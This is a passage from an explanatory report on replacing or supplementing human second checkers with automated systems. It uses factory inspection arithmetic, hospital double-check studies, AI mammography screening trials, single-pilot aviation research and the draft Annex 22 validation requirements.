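The levels don't rest on much evidence for people either. Swain and Guttmann called them "interim values" and picked them because they gave believable results. They had first tried spacing the levels evenly, but abandoned this because the jump from zero to low dependence was much too large. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the values unchanged for more than forty years, although nobody documented a technical basis for them. Their own first estimates come from students operating a simulated nuclear plant.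 For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, with at most 16 trials for each pair. The paired actions were also steps within one operator's task, rather than two people's examinations of the same item.

Yang and Park's formula for estimating dependence from data is more useful to a factory than the fixed levels. If the first inspector misses w planted defects and the second check misses m of those, then

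degree of dependence = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p)).

Suppose that the first inspector misses 300 of 1,000 planted defects and the second misses 120 of those 300. With p = 0.3, the dependence is (120 − 90) / (300 × 0.7), or about 14%, which is moderate. The factory can get its joint miss rate, 120 out of 1,000, without this calculation, but the degree of dependence lets it compare pairs whose members have different miss rates. It can also help locate the cause. If dependence is high when the second inspector sees the first one's result and falls when she doesn't, she has been following him. If it stays high, they probably have trouble with the same defects.

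### Experiments with two inspectors

Psychologists have tested whether people check an item less carefully when they know someone else also checks it. Cymek and Manzey (2022) gave participants three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check the quality of chemicals, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair.

Cymek reports that neither member of the pair loafed when the second could not see the first's ratings. When the second could see them and the first was highly reliable, the second checked much less and did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. Even so, the pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

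Cymek then removed the competing tasks and made the work resemble reading mammograms. In her first experiment, 60 people searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. They had to move a sharpening tool across each image with the mouse, which let Cymek record how much of the image they uncovered and for how long. One image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while the others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair and that neither could see the other's marks.

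People did not loaf when they worked in pairs. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together find 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so the pairs did slightly better than independence would predict. This seems to be because the members of pairs each did a little better than people working alone, finding 50% and 46%, although this difference could be due to chance. At those rates, independence would predict 73%, so the pairs lost very little to shared misses. The pairs also averaged 3.0 false alarms over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

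In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had scripted but presented as the first inspector's. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the images. Then they stopped, as if the first inspector had become tired, leaving nine targets for the second inspectors to find on their own.

The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, and made far fewer false alarms, 0.4 on average against 3.8. But they found 34% of the nine unmarked targets, almost as many as people working alone, who found 36%. The pairs found 67% of those targets, close to the result of the blinded experiment. Cymek therefore saw no clear advantage for either arrangement in the pairs' overall performance.

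Cymek formed the pairs in this comparison after the experiment, by combining the results of people who had worked on unconnected computers and never seen each other's work. In the second experiment, the second member of each pair had responded to the script, not to the first member. If a real colleague had missed a target, the next person might have skipped that image for the same reason. The experiment therefore shows how people behave after a reliable colleague fails, but not how much a real pair loses when one member can see what the other has marked.

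Other studies that Cymek reviews suggest that the colleague's reliability matters. In one, people spent less time proofreading a document and missed more errors when someone highly reliable had already checked it, but not when the first checker was less reliable. In another, participants looked for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper component. Some of them expected a very experienced partner but soon saw that he had found only 66% of the flaws, and they did not loaf. So a factory that improves its first check may weaken its second, because the second checker may make less effort.

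Results from actual mammography are mixed. Some studies found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or an increase in false alarms that outweighed the gain. A Dutch study that compared blinded and non-blinded second reading found slightly more cancers and slightly more false alarms with blinded reading.

### Double checks of medicines in hospitals

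Hospitals have collected more evidence on double checks in daily work than most industries, and much of it is discouraging. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which Westbrook and her colleagues observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital giving more than 5,100 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but the nurses did a truly independent check for only 1% of these. For 93%, they shared information during the check, for instance by naming the drug before the colleague had looked at it.

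Doses that received the required double check had no fewer errors than doses for which nurses skipped the check or did not finish it. The rates were 72 and 71 errors per 100 doses, counting every departure from the prescription or the instructions. This is strong evidence that the hospital was not getting the protection its policy was meant to provide, but weaker evidence that double checks do nothing. Independent checks were too rare to assess, and only about 6% of the doses lacked a complete double check, so a moderate benefit could have been missed in such a small comparison group.

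Human Reliability reports that errors were somewhat less common when nurses asked for a double check that the policy did not require. Perhaps a check works better when someone has a reason to want it, but the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

A children's intensive care unit in the United States went further and stopped requiring independent double checks for most high-risk medicines. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) covered 40 months and 4,417 children, and found no difference in errors or patient harm between the periods before and after the change. However, the unit counted only errors that staff reported. If the second nurse had been catching mistakes that nobody else would notice, those mistakes would now reach patients without appearing in the figures. The result is therefore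 much more reassuring about errors with visible consequences than about other errors.

Planted errors get around this problem, but nobody can plant them on a real ward, so researchers use simulations. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned pairs of nurses to single or double checks. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that a double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%. Only two pairs caught the wrong dose with a single check and seven with a double check, so the exact percentages mean little. But an average over both errors would have hidden that most pairs missed the wrong dose even with a double check.

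Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues report a larger test, the best so far, in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). They had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepare and give medicines in two-hour simulations with planted errors. Every nurse used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. Single checks found 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks found 77.7%, but double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

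The gain of 11 percentage points is about half of what two independent checks should have produced. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors, so two independent nurses should have missed 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%. They missed 22.3%, close to the 22.5% given by the handbook's formula for high dependence. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how large the loss was, even though the nurses were following a protocol meant to make them independent.

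Part of the loss came from loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The double check brought them no significant gain, and their results with it were, if anything, slightly worse (67% against 73%). Experienced nurses improved from 63% to 82.5% with a double check. A hospital that measured only the average would miss this difference between the groups.

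According to Westbrook's article, nurses in this trial who worked in pairs were 10% less likely to detect planted errors than those who worked alone, which seems to contradict the trial's main result. The figure probably refers to the individual nurse within a pair. Both results can be true, because two people who each look less carefully may still find more errors between them than one careful person. The decision whether to keep a second check should depend on the pair's combined result.

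The reviews are no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Outside healthcare, a review by McMullan and colleagues (2023), summarised by Human Reliability, found nine studies and no evidence that two people detect more errors than one. Most of the nine used small groups of students, and five had participants monitor automated equipment, which differs from inspecting an item after a colleague.

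Differences in working conditions may explain why Cymek's pairs did so well and the nurses so badly. Her participants had one task and no interruptions, and they worked with a stranger for about an hour. Nurses have several patients at a time, and on the wards they nearly always tell each other what to expect. Cymek and Manzey found loafing in a similar condition, with several tasks and a visible first result. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the simulation trial the nurses checked independently, and the less experienced ones still did worse as first checkers than when they checked alone.

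Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. ECRI defends independent double checks but wants hospitals to use them selectively. In practice, both would abolish many of the checks nurses now perform, and they differ mainly on who should choose the remaining ones.

On the inspection line, about 23 defects escape each month if the inspectors behave like Cymek's pairs, and nearer 49 if they behave like the nurses in the simulation trial. A highly dependent machine that lets 45 through would be a small improvement if the true figure is 49, but would almost double the escapes if it is 23.

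A factory that does find 49 should not rush to buy the machine either. If the second inspector misses so much because she can see what the first one has marked, hiding his marks might lower the number at almost no cost. The factory would then need to measure the improved human check and compare the machine with that.

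## Choosing whether the machine replaces, supplements or sorts for people

A factory that knows how many defects its two inspectors miss together still has to decide where to put the machine. The same machine can reduce escapes in one position and increase them in another, so picking the most accurate model does not settle the matter. There are five main arrangements:

- The machine replaces the second checker, so one person and the machine both examine every item.
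- The machine makes an extra check, and two people go on working as before.
- The machine scores every item, and the score determines whether one person or two examine it.
- The machine clears low-risk items by itself, and people examine only the rest.
- The machine checks everything first, and a person examines only the items it rejects.

Replacing the second checker with a machine halves the labour and still gives every item two checks. Adding the machine as an extra check saves no labour but keeps the existing protection, so it suits a factory whose problem is too many missed defects rather than too few inspectors. Having the machine score items lets people concentrate on those most likely to be defective. Letting it clear items alone saves more labour, but no person then checks the items it clears wrongly. Having a person confirm only the machine's rejections saves the most labour and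 prevents many false alarms, but that person can't catch defects the machine misses.

### Rules for combining two verdicts

An organisation that uses two checks needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose that each inspector on the line misses 30% of the 250 defects and wrongly rejects 2% of the 49,750 sound items, and that the inspectors' errors are independent.

If the factory rejects an item when either inspector objects, it catches 91% of defects but also rejects 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of the sound items, or about 1,970 a month.

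If both inspectors must object, the factory wrongly rejects only about 20 sound items (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%), but it finds only 49% of the defects (0.7 × 0.7). One inspector working alone would find 70%.

The choice between the two rules depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rejecting on either objection finds 105 more defects but also rejects 1,950 more sound items, or about 19 for every extra defect. That may be worthwhile for a plastic casing that costs little to scrap. In cancer screening, a wrong rejection means calling a healthy woman back for more tests, and 19 of those for each extra cancer would be harder to defend.

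A third person can arbitrate when the two inspectors disagree, by examining the 105 defective and 1,950 sound items in dispute more carefully. If she recognises 90% of the defects and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound items, the line finds 217 defects, or 87%, and wrongly rejects about 215 sound items. Compared with rejecting on either objection, the factory misses ten or eleven more defects but keeps about 1,755 more sound items. Arbitration adds 2,055 examinations to the 100,000 that the two inspectors already make.

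The results depend heavily on how good the arbitrator is. With an arbitrator no better than the inspectors, the process would catch only 78% of defects and wrongly reject about 59 good items. Even a perfect arbitrator can't catch defects that both inspectors passed, because those items never reach her. She also sees about 19 false alarms for every real defect, and may start to assume that each new dispute is another false alarm.

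Breast screening programmes have long relied on arbitration. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, double reading with arbitration increases cancer detection by 6–15% while keeping recalls for further tests low. When British researchers tried older detection software as an alternative to double reading, recalls rose significantly. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* adds that arbitration takes a lot of radiologists' time, so a machine that causes many more disputes can use up part of the time it saves.

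### What the arithmetic predicts for each arrangement

The table applies all five arrangements to the inspection line. It assumes a machine that misses 20% of defects, wrongly rejects 2% of sound items and makes its errors independently of the inspectors. It also assumes that the highest-scoring tenth of the items contains 225 of the 250 defects and the lowest-scoring 60% contains 10. One objection is enough to reject an item, except in the last row, where the person has to agree with the machine.

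| Arrangement | Examinations by people a month | Defects that escape | Sound items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors, no machine | 100,000 | 23 | 1,970 |
| Machine replaces the second inspector | 50,000 | 15 | 1,970 |
| Machine makes an extra check | 100,000 | 5 | 2,930 |
| Two inspectors for the highest-scoring tenth, one for the rest | 55,000 | 28 | 1,090 |
| Machine alone clears the lowest-scoring 60%, two inspectors for the rest | 40,000 | 32 | 780 |
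| Machine checks first, a person confirms its rejections | 1,200 | 110 | 20 |

Real machines miss some of the same defects that people miss, so the rows for replacement and the extra check are probably too favourable. The extra check also shows diminishing returns. The second inspector finds 52 or 53 more defects, with about 19 wrong rejections for each. The machine, as a third checker, finds only 18 more, with about 53 wrong rejections for each, because the two inspectors have already caught the easy defects.

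The last row looks very poor, but the factory can improve it by having the machine send more items to the person. If she examined the whole highest-scoring tenth and still missed 30% of the defects in it, 92 or 93 defects would escape. But she would have only 5,000 items to examine, so she could spend far longer on each. If the extra time let her find 90% of the defects in that tenth, 47 or 48 would escape.

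In this table, using the score to reduce human checking increases escapes, whether one person or nobody examines the low-scoring items. This must happen if inspectors work exactly as before, because they won't find more defects when a check is removed. Scoring can beat two inspectors only if people do better work on the items they still examine, and a large Swedish trial suggests that they can.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

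In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this with having an AI system, Transpara, score the images first. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which ran at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other. The analysis included 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

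Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The top score went to 3,800 examinations, or 7.2%, so most women in the AI group had one human reader. A reader who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The radiologists could see the score in their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. If an examination was in the riskiest 1%, they were supposed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

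Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. Nearly all of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so false alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The AI group required 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2% after allowing for the slightly different group sizes. The AI group also had 65 more consensus meetings, very few compared with the 48,444 readings saved.

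A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw numbers as 82 and 93.

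The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase, and a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that the AI arrangement is not much worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

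Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The gain in sensitivity is probably real, but it's less straightforward than it looks because its calculation includes every additional cancer found as a success. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the 65 additional cancers would probably have appeared later, and screening is meant to find those early. Others may never have caused any trouble, and some of the difference may be chance.

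Hernström and colleagues give some reasons to worry less about harmless cancers. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to spread, and about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. But the largest increase among the invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

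The single reader in MASAI knew the AI score of every examination and, for scores of 8 and 9, could also see the AI's marks, so the trial does not show that one radiologist alone is as good as two. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert with high ones. This influence could also lead to automation bias, but in the trial it seems to have done more good than harm. The readers did not follow the system blindly, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group.

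MASAI therefore tested a package of scores, marks, instructions and fewer readings. No group had a single reader without AI, and none had two readers with full AI support, so the results don't show how much each part contributed. Gommers said in the press material that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every examination. A factory that removed its second inspector and hid the machine's scores from the first would be using an arrangement the trial did not test.

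The radiologists were also mostly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

### ScreenTrustCAD and the replacement of the second reader

A study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm came much closer to testing a plain replacement. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every examination independently. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

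Because all three read every examination, the researchers could work out what would have happened with different combinations of readers.

| First readers | Flagged examinations | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

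Replacing one radiologist with AI increased flags by 21%, but recalls fell by 4% because the consensus discussion dismissed so many of the additional flags, as arbitration is meant to do. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that in a population of 100,000 women, the replacement would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions.

Subtracting the rows shows how the AI differed from the second radiologist, whom it would replace. The AI alone flagged 1,898 examinations. The consensus radiologists recalled 87 of these women, and 19 had cancer. The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030 examinations, from which 160 women were recalled and 8 had cancer. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would therefore have missed 8 cancers and found 19 others. About one in five of the women recalled because of the AI alone had cancer, compared with one in twenty for the second radiologist alone.

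These figures may understate how many women would be recalled if AI replaced the second radiologist. When only the AI had flagged an image, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had already looked and found nothing, and they dismissed more than 95% of these flags. If the hospital removed the second radiologist, they would know of only one negative reading and might dismiss fewer. Dembrower and colleagues point out that knowing about both negative readings may also have led the radiologists to dismiss some real cancers, in which case the study underestimates what the AI can find.

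The combination with AI alone corresponds to the last arrangement on the list, in which the machine checks first and people confirm its rejections. It found 246 cancers, almost as many as two radiologists did, with 47% fewer recalls. This was much better than expected from the inspection line calculation, because the AI flagged most of the cancers and the radiologists confirmed nearly all of those. But the radiologists could sometimes also see that a colleague had flagged the same image, which they could not in real use. About 94% of the mammograms would have no human reader, so radiologists would also get less practice.

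The study cannot show how many cancers all three readers missed. It counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of screening, so unlike MASAI, it had no interval cancers to compare.

It also matters which person the machine replaces. In the simulations reported in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when the AI replaced the second reader. When an organisation pairs a junior with a senior checker, the second check may be the more valuable one.

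Replacing the second human check with AI may not halve the total work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. In a simulation where the system replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%.

### Routine use in Germany

German screening also requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. In the PRAIM study, 12 sites kept both readers and gave them AI support they could use or ignore. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the study's 461,818 women and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023.

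The system tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. For about 1.5%, it provided an extra check called a "safety net". The radiologist first made her own judgement, and the system showed a warning and the area that had triggered it only if she found nothing suspicious. She could then change her verdict or keep it.

Radiologists using the system saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, which is a large number of diagnoses for a small amount of extra work. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the system had tagged as normal.

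After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. But more than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent benefit, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. It was needed because some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, so the group without AI contained more of the women likely to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and it held up, but a randomised trial like MASAI does not need it. The study is most convincing as evidence that many different radiologists can use such a system in daily work without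 a rise in recalls.

People had read every image, but the researchers also calculated afterwards what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The AI group would have missed only the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the examinations tagged as normal.

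### Leaving low-risk images unread in Spain

The Spanish AITIC trial compared ordinary double reading with an arrangement in which no person reads low-risk images. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results for 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial used the same version of Transpara and the same low-risk cutoff as MASAI. In the AI arrangement, the software classified examinations with scores from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers applied both arrangements to every woman.

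| | Double reading without AI | AI clears low-risk images |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI arrangement cut readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers, but it failed the trial's test for recalls, which rose by 14.8% against a preset margin of 5%. About 220 more women were recalled, roughly seven for each additional cancer. The extra recalls were about as likely to reveal cancer as the ordinary ones, so a programme might well accept them. But the result does not support the claim that AI saves work with no downside for the women.

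One reason for the rise may be the rule for combining verdicts. An earlier paper about the same programme, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, states that Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader wants to, without consensus or arbitration. If the trial kept this rule, nobody reviewed the additional cases that the AI flagged before the women were recalled. The Stockholm hospital did have such a review, and its recalls fell.

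The AI arrangement missed 24 cancers that double reading found, but found 54 that double reading missed. Of the 24, 11 were in low-risk images that nobody would have read. Radiologists with AI support saw the other 13 and did not recall the women. Reading every image would therefore have prevented fewer than half of these misses. But under the AI arrangement the 11 women would have had no chance of a diagnosis at that visit, whereas in MASAI one radiologist would have looked at their images.

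Radiologists would have to read about 1,800 of the 19,917 low-risk examinations, twice each, to find one more cancer. Whether that is worth it depends partly on what else they could do with the time. Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, so a programme that uses it should be more careful about leaving images unread. As in ScreenTrustCAD, the paired design rules out a comparison of interval cancers. Double reading will have missed some cancers in the low-risk images too, so 11 is a minimum.

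### What screening programmes can take from this in 2026

In 2026, an expert panel of the European Cancer Prevention Organization backed AI-supported reading. Its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls MASAI a milestone and says the trial's final results confirm the role of AI-supported reading in the future of screening. The paper is advisory, so each screening programme still has to decide for itself. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told ecancer that programmes should introduce AI cautiously and keep monitoring it, but Eisemann and colleagues call for urgent efforts to put AI into screening guidelines.

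The evidence is stronger for some arrangements than for others. MASAI's arrangement was tested in a randomised trial with two years of follow-up. For replacing the second reader, ScreenTrustCAD provides good evidence about cancers found at screening but none about those that appeared later. AITIC and PRAIM's calculation support leaving low-risk images unread, though recalls were higher in AITIC.

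A programme unwilling to remove any human reading can still use AI as an extra check. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers looked again at the area it had marked. This keeps the existing check intact, but the programme has to find time for the extra reviews.

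A programme has to set the machine's threshold to suit the arrangement it chooses. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish simulation in which Transpara cleared examinations by itself up to a score of 3. When paired with one radiologist, it sent cases to consensus from a score of 8.74, and as the only reader it called them abnormal from 7.57. A machine that clears images alone must almost never miss a cancer, but one working beside a radiologist can be more selective about what it flags. A factory that moves its machine from extra check to sole checker should therefore change the threshold and measure the machine's errors again.

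### Why the second pilot is harder to replace

A radiologist who reads an image second has one main task, and the image will look the same an hour later. The second pilot of an airliner also checks a colleague's work, but as part of a much larger job. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with more automation to compensate. This could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights.

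The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey of pilots and two sets of flight simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

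Cross-checking was one of three main problems. Software can check some predictable actions, such as whether a pilot has entered a plausible altitude, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the full range of cross-checks. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The two pilots caught the error only after the other one returned and they went through the decision together. A program that compared the pilot's entries with his plan would have missed the error, because the plan was wrong.

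The pilot may also fall ill or fall asleep. A colleague can notice sweating, closed eyes or odd remarks, and can ask a question if something seems wrong. In an older simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation. Rutten et al. found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. A system that monitors for strange inputs would be slow to detect it during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

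The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup. People think less clearly just after waking, and earlier research suggests that this can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask. Meanwhile, the pilot at the controls would be flying, navigating and talking to air traffic control alone. Going to the toilet is also a safety problem for that pilot, because nobody else is awake to fly.

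The study was limited because manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they are developing, and at least one of the simulator experiments had few participants. Crews also handled an engine fire no worse after one pilot had been flying alone, although the resting pilot had already been awake for a few minutes when it broke out. Rutten and colleagues therefore showed that the proposal's supporters have not yet proved it safe, not that it is dangerous. That is enough to stop the proposal when the rule demands equivalence.

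EASA also found that, with current cockpit designs, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (Flying, *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*). The agency wants more research and new technology before it can recommend going further (AIN, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, 2025).

Some second checkers in factories resemble the second pilot more than the second radiologist, because they do more than check. In the weighing room, the second operator may also help lift a heavy drum, take over when her colleague needs a break, or call for help if he breathes in something harmful. A scanner can do none of this, even if it reads every label correctly. The manager should therefore watch the second operator for a few shifts before removing her, and write down everything she does besides checking. If the list is long, the scanner may still be worth buying as an extra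 check, but it will not free her for other work.

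## Testing the automated checker before it takes over

Once a factory has chosen an arrangement, it has to test the machine in the role it will have. The supplier's figures aren't enough, because the factory's lighting, products and first inspector will differ from those in the supplier's tests.

*Annex 22* is a useful guide to such a test. It is a six-page draft by the EU's medicines inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates. It would apply to AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in drug manufacturing. A factory that makes plastic casings wouldn't have to follow it, but most of its steps work just as well for testing a model that checks the casings for scratches.

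As of December 2026, nobody has to follow the draft Annex 22, and its wording can still change. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, reports in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) that the 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the annex was still a draft in November 2026. EMA at first expected a final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

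### Describing the task

Under clause 3.1, the manufacturer describes in detail what the model will do and what inputs it will receive, including rare ones. An expert in the process takes responsibility for this description, and the manufacturer approves it before testing starts. For the inspection line, a good description would be "examines black and grey casings after the first inspector and rejects those with cracks, dents or scratches longer than 3 mm". "Finds defective casings" would be too vague, because it would not make clear that nobody has tested the machine on white casings.

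Clause 3.2 divides the inputs into subgroups, such as types of defect, sites or equipment. Suppose the line's 250 monthly defects are 180 scratches, 60 dents and 10 cracks. A machine that misses all 10 cracks and 40 other defects has the same 20% miss rate as one that misses a fifth of each type. If a cracked casing can give someone an electric shock, the factory needs to know the miss rate for cracks as well as the overall rate.

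Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from the approved way of working, by risk. The tool rated every deviation at one site as low or medium risk. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. It gave low scores to deviations whose descriptions lacked words such as "sterile", including some that were high-risk. If the company had tested the tool separately for each site, it would probably have found the problem before anyone at the packaging site relied on the tool.

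### Deciding how good is good enough

Clause 4.3 requires acceptance criteria "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces", so the manufacturer must know how well the existing process performs. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this.

A machine that catches more defects than the second inspector may still miss the ones the first inspector misses. The factory should therefore compare the first inspector and the machine, working together, with the two inspectors together. The figure to match is the two inspectors' escape rate of 9%, or about 23 escapes a month.

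The simplest way to apply clause 4.3 is to require that the machine score at least as well as people in the test, but this rule is unreliable when the test is small. With 100 planted defects, a machine that raises the true joint miss rate from 9% to 12% still has more than a one-in-five chance of scoring 9% or lower and passing. A machine exactly as good as the second inspector would fail almost half the time.

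A non-inferiority test deals with this by setting a margin beforehand, as the MASAI trial did for interval cancers. Suppose the factory could accept 5 more escapes a month out of 250 defects, a margin of 2 percentage points. The machine passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two pairs excludes any increase larger than that.

The number of planted defects needed depends mostly on how good the machine is. If it is exactly as good as the second inspector, and the two make their errors independently, the factory needs about 2,500 planted defects for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, or about 10,000 with a 1-point margin. If the machine lowers the joint miss rate to 6%, about 350 are enough for the 2-point margin.

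Read literally, clause 4.3 allows no margin, so a drug manufacturer that wants one will have to justify it. Margins can also add up. If each new version of the machine may be 2 percentage points worse than the last, three replacements could raise the joint miss rate from 9% to 15%, even though every version passed its test. The factory can prevent this by comparing every version with the original human result.

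A greater weakness of clause 4.3 is that it is easy to meet when the human check is poor. If the two inspectors miss so many of the same defects that 49 escape each month, a machine that lets 45 through meets the requirement. In one of the nursing simulations, a single check caught the wrong dose only 9% of the time, so software that caught it 10% of the time would have counted as an improvement. The factory can improve the human check first, and it can also add a limit that doesn't depend on people, such as a miss rate below 5% for cracks.

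### How many defects the test needs

A machine that misses 5% of cracks will catch all of *n* cracks with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59 cracks. So if the machine catches all 59, the factory can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, the factory needs to test the machine on 299 cracks with no misses, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of cracks needed is 3 divided by the limit on the miss rate.

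At a defect rate of 0.5%, about 60,000 items, or about five weeks of production, contain 299 natural defects. The two inspectors together find only 91% of defects, so the factory would need nearly 66,000 items to collect 299, and the collection would lack the defects that both inspectors miss. Rare types take much longer to collect. At ten cracks a month, collecting 59 takes about six months.

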